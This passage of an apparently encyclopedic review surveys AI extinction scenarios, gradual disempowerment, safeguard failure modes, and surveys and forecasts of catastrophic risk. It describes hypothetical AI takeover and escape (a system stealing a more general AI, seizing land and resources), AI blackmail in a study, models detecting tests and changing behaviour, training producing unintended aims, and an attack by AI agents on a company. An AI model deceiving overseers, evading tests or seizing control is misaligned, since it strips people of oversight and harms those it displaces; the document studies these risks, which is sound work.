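Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing, though he considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail study provide some evidence about the third. Today's AI is probably furthest from the fourth, because data centres and power stations need large workforces. A system that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them.

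The team also recognised that an adversary could combine methods. Survivors of one disaster would be less able to withstand another, so several attacks that would each fail to cause extinction might do so together. This makes the verdicts on individual methods somewhat less reassuring.

### Extinction after control is lost

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND imagined the events in the wrong order. In the group's view, an AI system would take control first and could kill people afterwards. It could make some people act against others, as human rulers have done in many genocides without advanced technology. If nobody could ever take back control, the system would also have practically unlimited time.

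This reply greatly weakens two obstacles. A system that nobody can stop does not need to hide, and it has time to reach isolated communities. But the reply assumes that AI has already gained permanent control of the world, which is the most disputed part of the argument. Even then, the system would need to manage without human workers and have a reason to kill people.

Vermeer's team at RAND thought extinction implausible in their three scenarios unless somebody intended it, but that conclusion does not extend to every scenario. An AI system with permanent control might cover farmland with solar panels for its own purposes and not care that people starved. Instrumental convergence suggests this kind of danger. It differs from the RAND scenarios, in which the harm comes from something people already recognise as a weapon or a pollutant. The study is therefore better evidence against extinction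 through a quick attack on a functioning civilisation than against a slow extinction under an AI's control.

### Who would intend the deaths

People who hear warnings about extinction often ask how it would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answer with five stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal, his field's best-known prize, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety, as Gowers recounts.

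They sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one it matches. A war started to kill some people counts as intentional even if nobody meant it to kill almost everyone.

| Who intends to kill | Story in brief | A point at which people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain jobs, legal rights and votes, and farmland goes to machines until people starve | Before people lose their political majority |
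| States | Armies of drones follow fixed rules for retaliation, and border clashes grow into a world war | When leaders hand over the decision to retaliate |
| Institutions | Robotics companies build private armies and fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen | When legislatures fail to agree on rules for the companies |
| Individuals | A small group uses simulated worlds to rehearse killing everyone | While the group is still rehearsing |
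| AI | A social media system steals a more general AI and wins a war with human allies, and the machines later turn living things into raw material | When a bribed employee copies the AI |

The last column is an inference from the stories, since Critch and Tsimerman chose not to offer remedies. They thought most solutions raised political questions about who should hold the power to prevent such events. They also left out extinction through falling birth rates.

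The five categories cover every possible case by logic alone, because either nobody intends to kill or somebody does, so their completeness is not evidence that any of the stories could happen. Critch and Tsimerman also use a lower standard than RAND, because they include events that kill "almost all" humans. Three of the stories end in a war or an attack that kills most people, with no account of what happens to those in remote places. RAND's team would not count these as extinctions without further steps.

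The first and last stories explain much better why any survivors would also die. In both, machines run an economy that no longer needs people and take over the land or living matter people depend on. Hiding somewhere remote helps only while the machines have no use for that place.

### Following the chain to its end

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) breaks extinction scenarios into separate steps. An AI system does something hazardous, the action has serious effects in the real world, and the effects spread widely. People fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

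These steps help in interpreting the incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was hazardous and affected a real company, so it is good evidence for the first two steps. It provides very little evidence about whether harm from AI could spread across the world, and none about whether humanity could recover.

The Sienickis call their method a "failure-mode analysis", after a technique engineers use to find how a machine might break. They do not estimate probabilities. They distinguish three endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent human disempowerment. Avoiding one does not guarantee avoiding the others.

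They also warn that different safeguards can share a weakness. Suppose a monitoring team and an emergency shutdown each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail only 1% of the time. If both depend on the same computer network and fail whenever it does, they fail together 10% of the time. A hostile superintelligence would have a reason to attack the network if it could, so the 10% figure is more realistic in that case.

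Less useful is their formula for the gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is society's ability to understand, restrain and interrupt them. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. But the Sienickis acknowledge that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. A widening gap may still be safe if the margin was large to begin with, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

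### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control to AI without the decisive moment of takeover that many other accounts involve. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A coffee shop, for example, serves what customers want because they have wages to spend. In the United States, labour income equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

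If AI does most work better and more cheaply, people's wages shrink, and so does their influence. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to please its citizens. These effects reinforce one another, because companies that gain from the change can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

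Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an invented example, an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the part that people control grows from 100 to 200. People are twice as rich but control a fifth of the economy instead of all of it, which is relative disempowerment. If machines then bid up the price of land, energy and food fivefold, people's 200 units buy only as much of these as 40 units did before, which is absolute disempowerment. If this went far enough, people could no longer feed themselves.

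Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous by owning the machines or receiving a universal basic income. They doubt that this would keep people in charge, since AI would make a growing share of the decisions, too quickly and on too large a scale for owners to check. The worry is reasonable, but owners can set limits without checking every decision, as shareholders do with a company's managers. The argument is more convincing if competition or new laws also remove those limits.

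*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations, investors and stable trade. If AI badly damaged the societies that provide these things, its development might stall before people had permanently lost control.

This difficulty is greater for another slow route, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls "accumulative" risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In this scenario, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions, weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" risk, which comes from a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

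Suppose, for example, that a society has 100 points of resilience, loses 5 a year to disruptions caused by AI, and restores 4 a year through repairs. It could survive a shock that removes 40 points at first, but after 60 years the same shock would destroy it. Raising repairs to 5 points a year would prevent the decline, without anyone having to identify the final shock in advance. But resilience is hard to measure in a real society. Kasirzadeh lists ways to look for dangerous thresholds, including historical trends and expert judgement, but does not try to set any.

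| | Sudden takeover | AI-run economy | Accumulating harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people lose control | A system outwits or overpowers them | They hand over work and decisions for years | Their institutions weaken and then collapse |
| Does AI need to seek power? | Usually | No | No |
| Time to notice | Possibly very little | Years, though prosperity may hide the change | Years, but the breaking point may be unclear |
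| Main obstacle to extinction | Survivors, and the system's need for human workers | People may keep property, votes and public support | Survivors can live without modern institutions, and AI may collapse too |

The AI-run economy is the more plausible of the two slow routes to extinction. It does not require a machine that intends to kill anyone, and by the time it threatens people's food supply, the machines can operate without human workers. The other route, accumulating harms, could do terrible damage, but if the resulting collapse also disabled AI, no AI would remain to pursue the survivors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path similar to the first route, in which people lose their jobs to AI and then cannot afford what they need to live. Much of the remedy would therefore depend less on AI laboratories than on how governments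 manage the spread of AI and make sure that people's basic needs are met.

The slow routes also give people more chances to change course, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Why a good story can mislead

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to examine and to believe, but less likely to come true. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Every Californian flood is also a North American one, but the second group gave higher estimates because the earthquake supplied a cause that made the disaster easier to picture.

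Critch and Tsimerman's stories have the same effect. A reader who finds the stolen AI and the bribed employee convincing may come to think extinction more likely, although that exact sequence will almost certainly never happen. The opposite mistake is to reject the whole category because one story is far-fetched. If AI could cause extinction in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a one in 10,000 chance, the total probability would be 10%. Nobody can count the real number of ways, so nobody can calculate the total from stories alone.

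A scenario's purpose also affects how much weight it deserves. Critch and Tsimerman hoped to build public support for preventive measures, which gave them a reason to choose memorable stories. RAND's team began as sceptics, and the obstacles it identified are more informative than another frightening story. Readers have little agreed method for comparing the two. CFG, a European think tank, cites a literature review that found no standard frameworks for using foresight in technology governance.

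Scenarios are much more useful for identifying obstacles to extinction than for estimating how likely people are to let those obstacles fail. Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases. These measures would make it harder for a hostile AI system to cause extinction, and they would be worth considering even if no such system ever existed.

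### Rehearsals and early warnings

A written scenario includes only the choices its author thought of, whereas role-playing exercises let other people choose. Shahar Avin, who led CSER's classification, also helped create Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018. Players take the parts of governments and AI companies and decide what to build, what to keep secret and when to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the game's aims as exploring possible futures and making players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

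For that paper, an expert in structured interviews asked the game's three senior facilitators what they had learned. They reported that races between players made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered more than many players expected, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

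These lessons fit the worries about racing that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised in 2018 but do not independently confirm them. The designers wrote the rules that made racing dangerous, and the facilitators were recalling games they had run themselves. Players also face no real consequences for taking risks. The exercises are more useful for revealing what people overlook, such as how they would check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

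RAND runs similar exercises for people who work on American policy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. Participants acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. Repeating the scenario with different groups helps to distinguish the difficulty of the situation from the habits of one group, but four runs are too few to establish how a real government would behave.

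The other CSER method is to look for warnings that a scenario has begun. Avin and colleagues had suggested scanning for early signals, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone developed a way to choose them in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. Cremer and Whittlestone ask experts which milestones would have to come before some major development in AI, then draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would bring many other advances closer.

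One canary, or early warning sign, for RAND's four requirements might be robots that can repair a power station without human help. That ability would matter in several scenarios, including the AI-run economy, and outsiders could observe it without knowing a system's aims. Deception is a poorer canary because a system skilled at it might hide that skill.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings to give the public time to influence how governments manage AI. This works only if people agree beforehand on how to respond to a warning. AI that speeds up AI research would be an obvious early warning of an intelligence explosion, and METR has already measured such an acceleration at Anthropic. A government might respond to that result by slowing down if it fears a catastrophe, or by going faster if it believes it is in a race.

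## Surveys, forecasts and estimates of the probability

Nobody can measure the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so researchers ask people who might be able to judge it: AI scientists, specialists in AI risk, and forecasters with good records on other subjects. Their median estimates for extinction or something equally bad have ranged from about 0.4% to 10%, depending heavily on who replies and how the researchers word the question.

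### Surveys of AI researchers

In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this poll as a forerunner of their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

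| Group | Replies | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these people gave the highest estimates. Counting each group equally would lower the overall figure from 18% to 14%.

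*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, conducted in October 2023. The researchers wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Many respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

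| Cause named in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 37.8% gave at least a 10% probability to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

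The higher median for loss of control is odd, because extinction caused by an inability to control advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as mentioning a Californian earthquake did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

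About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### The effect of wording and audience

Grace and colleagues also found that the answers changed with how the question was asked. They gave half the respondents a probability and asked when AI would have that chance of outperforming people at every task. They gave the other half a date and asked for the probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

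The two groups' combined forecast was 2047. The forecast for automating every occupation was 69 years later, even though Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether businesses would adopt it. The two milestones are so similar that much of the gap may come from how the questions were worded.

They also cite a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their estimates would probably vary less, but a survey result of 5% is clearly not a measurement in the way that a count of asteroids is.

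Who is surveyed can matter just as much. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used almost the same question as Grace and colleagues, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

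The event lasted about an hour and influenced newcomers most. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The attendees' estimates were already about ten times the AI researchers' median before Soares spoke, so they were probably high more because of who chose to attend than because of what he said.

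### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts about world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, invited them to debate existential risk with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

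The tournament lasted four months. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the organisers designed the tournament to reward persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. Participants therefore had a reason to try to change one another's minds.

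*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on questions resolved within a few years. Experts know the subject better, though some may have entered the field because they were already worried. Most of the tournament's questions about this century will remain open for decades, but AI has already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

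The result badly surprised both groups, but the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the other group had. This is modest evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better. It does not test their view of the danger, since someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about whether people will keep control.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study asks people for anonymous judgements, shows them the group's answers and reasons, and lets them revise their judgements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in up to three such rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both Cambridge centres had researchers on the panel, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave.

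The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, both if companies and governments carried on as usual and if they took affordable precautions.

| Risk | Business as usual | With affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
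| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a disaster of that size could leave almost everyone alive. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

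The risks also overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows.

The sample probably pushed the estimates up. Of the 826 invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% led to a completed survey, and other experts nominated themselves. Participants rated only the risks in their own areas, which may be the ones that worry them most. They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and still disagreed after the discussion. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating any one of them. The panel expected affordable precautions to help most with several of the risks it rated highest.

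### Forecasts of when

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive can be just as hard to compare. Two forecasts from 2026 seem to differ by more than twenty years, but they are for different milestones.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a standing panel that answers new questions every month.

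| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Commercial AI beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost |
| Forecast | Probably 2027 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
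| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | A majority of the panel must agree that the milestone has arrived |

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the panel's 2050 date.

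Both forecasts could be right, because they concern different milestones. An AI company might automate its own research in 2027 long before AI could do every office job cheaply, and an unreleased system would not count for the panel. But this difference does not explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They expect automated research to lead quickly to much more general abilities, while most of the panel evidently does not.

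The forecasts also used different evidence. The panel answered months before METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of their scenario. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Neither group has a perfect record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They have also changed their methods. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier reliance on METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace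 a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but revisions this large suggest that the next measurement could move the date again.

The panel seems to have erred in the other direction. Experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Forecasts for mathematics have also moved earlier. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by around 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two years later the panel's median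 expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Part of the difference may come from the second question, which also counted substantial help.

The time-horizon forecast and the Olympiad result suggest that experts have been too cautious about tasks whose answers are easy to check. Both are weaker evidence about ordinary office work, which makes up most of the panel's definition of AGI and where AI has improved more slowly.

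### Why informed people disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement among the experts. A great deal of uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts agreed completely.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about the risk. He surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, about 10% of those he contacted, and found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a tool that people could control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive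 to preserve itself.

The two sides agreed more than one would expect from their arguments. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks.

Field found that the less worried respondents tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

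He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, which is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, their opinions barely changed.

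In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined arguments instead of polling people. They used several language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, and sorted each speaker's premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. Their material included 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

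They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises. On existential risk, most disagreements concerned forecasts and causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually alongside countermeasures, while Yampolskiy argues that a single failure to control a superintelligence could end in extinction. In debates about AI companions, by contrast, speakers disagreed more about values and what counts as a real human connection.

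Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers, which makes the method more credible. The result also fits the theoretical debate, where the main disputes are about how training shapes goals and whether people would get a second chance.

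Months of discussion in the tournament did little to bring experts' views closer together, though evidence should be able to do so if they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. Most likely, the evidence needed to settle the matter does not exist yet. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the result of every experiment so far and still disagree about a system far more capable than any researchers have tested.

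### Methods of estimating the risk

In 2020 three CSER researchers, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, reviewed the methods people had used to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards. Their paper, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, covers extrapolation from past events, models of how a disaster might unfold, and the opinions of individuals and groups. They judged the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy.

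They concluded that no method is best for every purpose. They were more critical of how often people who study existential risk repeat numbers from poorly applied methods when better ways of producing similar estimates exist.

The table applies those concerns to superintelligence. The judgements in it are not Beard, Rowe and Fox's own ratings.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Main weakness for superintelligence |
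|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | Survival of the genus *Homo* | Uses real events | No relevant events to count |
| Chain of premises | Carlsmith's six steps | Shows where people disagree | Each step is still a judgement |
| One-off survey | Grace and colleagues | Cheap for its size | Sensitive to wording and to who replies |
| Structured group | The tournament and the Delphi study | Participants can learn from one another | Slow, and agreement is no guarantee of accuracy |

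Past frequency is the most rigorous of these methods where it works. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it each year, its chance of surviving that long would have been

(1 − 1/870,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 10%

A higher annual risk would make its survival even more surprising, so the true figure is probably lower. Over a century, this gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's limit of about 1 in 8,700.

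The same formula sets no limit on the risk from superintelligence. People have lived alongside superintelligence for zero years, so the exponent is zero and the formula gives a survival probability of 1, whether the annual risk is one in two or one in a billion.

People disagree about which past events are similar enough to superintelligence to provide a base rate. No new technology that frightened people has ever caused human extinction, which suggests a very low risk, but less capable species have often fared badly when humans arrived, which suggests a high one. Choosing between these comparisons requires most of the judgement that the base rate was supposed to replace.

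### Combining estimates that differ

A government that consults several experts may want a single figure. If five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 12.7% and the median is 3%. A third method converts each probability to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes about 0.11.

Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives their geometric mean:

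(0.0010 × 0.0040 × 0.031 × 0.11 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.027

Converting this back into a probability gives 2.6%. The three methods respond very differently if one person becomes more extreme:

| | Original estimates | 50% becomes 90% | 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The mean of the five estimates depends mostly on the highest and hardly changes if the lowest falls a hundredfold. It still makes sense if one of the five people is right and nobody knows which, because it is then the average of five equally likely answers. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low estimates, so one person who says "practically impossible" can lower the result a lot.

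The same effect explains why Grace and colleagues reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one question, and a journalist could truthfully quote either figure.

Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, with Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. Some of these figures refer to extinction and others to permanent loss of control, so averaging them would combine answers to different questions.

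### Whether policy should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for a probability: the frequency of similar events, a well-tested theory, or a person's judgement. Asteroid experts can use the first two, but estimates of the risk from AI rest on judgement alone because there are no similar events and no such theory.

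They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the more pessimistic forecaster could still easily be right, because even with a 1% risk for each, there would be a 37% chance of no disasters. Telling which forecaster is right would take many more cases, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

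Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that an expert's hunch is not enough. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates of the risk, including very low ones.

Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism about reliability, but reply that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on". *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise treats subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, even though nobody can know the objective probability. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm.

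How precise an estimate must be depends on what the government is considering. In an invented example that counts only economic losses, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A testing programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth the money if

probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which is true for any probability above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support it. A long pause in AI development that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only above 10%, which neither would accept and Yampolskiy plainly would.

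Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the available estimates alone are a poor basis for very expensive or coercive measures. But the same uncertainty applies to a decision not to act. A government that rejects a pause because it considers the risk negligible is also relying on an estimate, even if it never states one.

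## Whether the concern is speculative or distracts from present harms

Some critics say that nobody can test the claim that superintelligence poses an existential risk, that the claim draws attention and money away from harms AI already does, and that it benefits the companies that repeat it. Critics often combine these objections, but each needs its own evidence, because an untestable claim might not distract anyone and a company could profit from a true warning.

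### What would count against the claim

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected that the claim of existential risk is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. He is right if the claim is only that a superintelligence could end humanity. If people are still alive in 2100, a believer can say that nobody has built the dangerous machine yet. There may also be nobody left to confirm the claim if it comes true.

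The argument behind the statement is easier to test, because several of its parts predict things that researchers can look for before a superintelligence exists. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looked for three of them: self-improvement that continues without people, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. He found no example of any in the sixty years since Good's paper. This is a better objection than Andreessen's, and the two contradict each other, because a theory has to be testable to fail a test.

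How much the missing examples matter depends on how strongly the theory led people to expect them by 2025. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability p, and the theory implies a chance q of seeing such an example by now. If nobody would see one were the theory false, then after seeing none the probability should fall to

p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

With p at 10%, the result is about 1% if q is 90% and about 8% if q is 20%. Good was writing about machines better than people at designing machines, and no such machine existed during those sixty years, so the smaller reduction, to about 8%, is more reasonable.

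El Louadi also argued that each improvement should take less effort if AI were improving itself. Annual spending on research and development had instead risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The spending figures are reasonable evidence, but the test scores are much weaker evidence because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

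The experiments and measurements of 2026 have changed parts of this record:

| Part of the argument | What would count against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Research goes no faster as AI does more of it | METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, though people still set the priorities |
| Systems can tell tests from real use | Models cannot detect tests | Some models detect tests and change their behaviour |
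| Training can produce unintended aims | Careful trials find none | Trials have found them, but it is unclear whether they last |
| Very different goals lead systems to seek power | Agents with different tasks show no such tendency | Mixed, and mostly from contrived scenarios |
| A superintelligence would defeat people | Nothing, until one exists | None |

Andreessen's charge therefore applies to the last row of the table but not to most of the others. None of the table's results amounts to the runaway self-improvement or uncorrectable misalignment that El Louadi looked for.

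### Whether precaution requires proof

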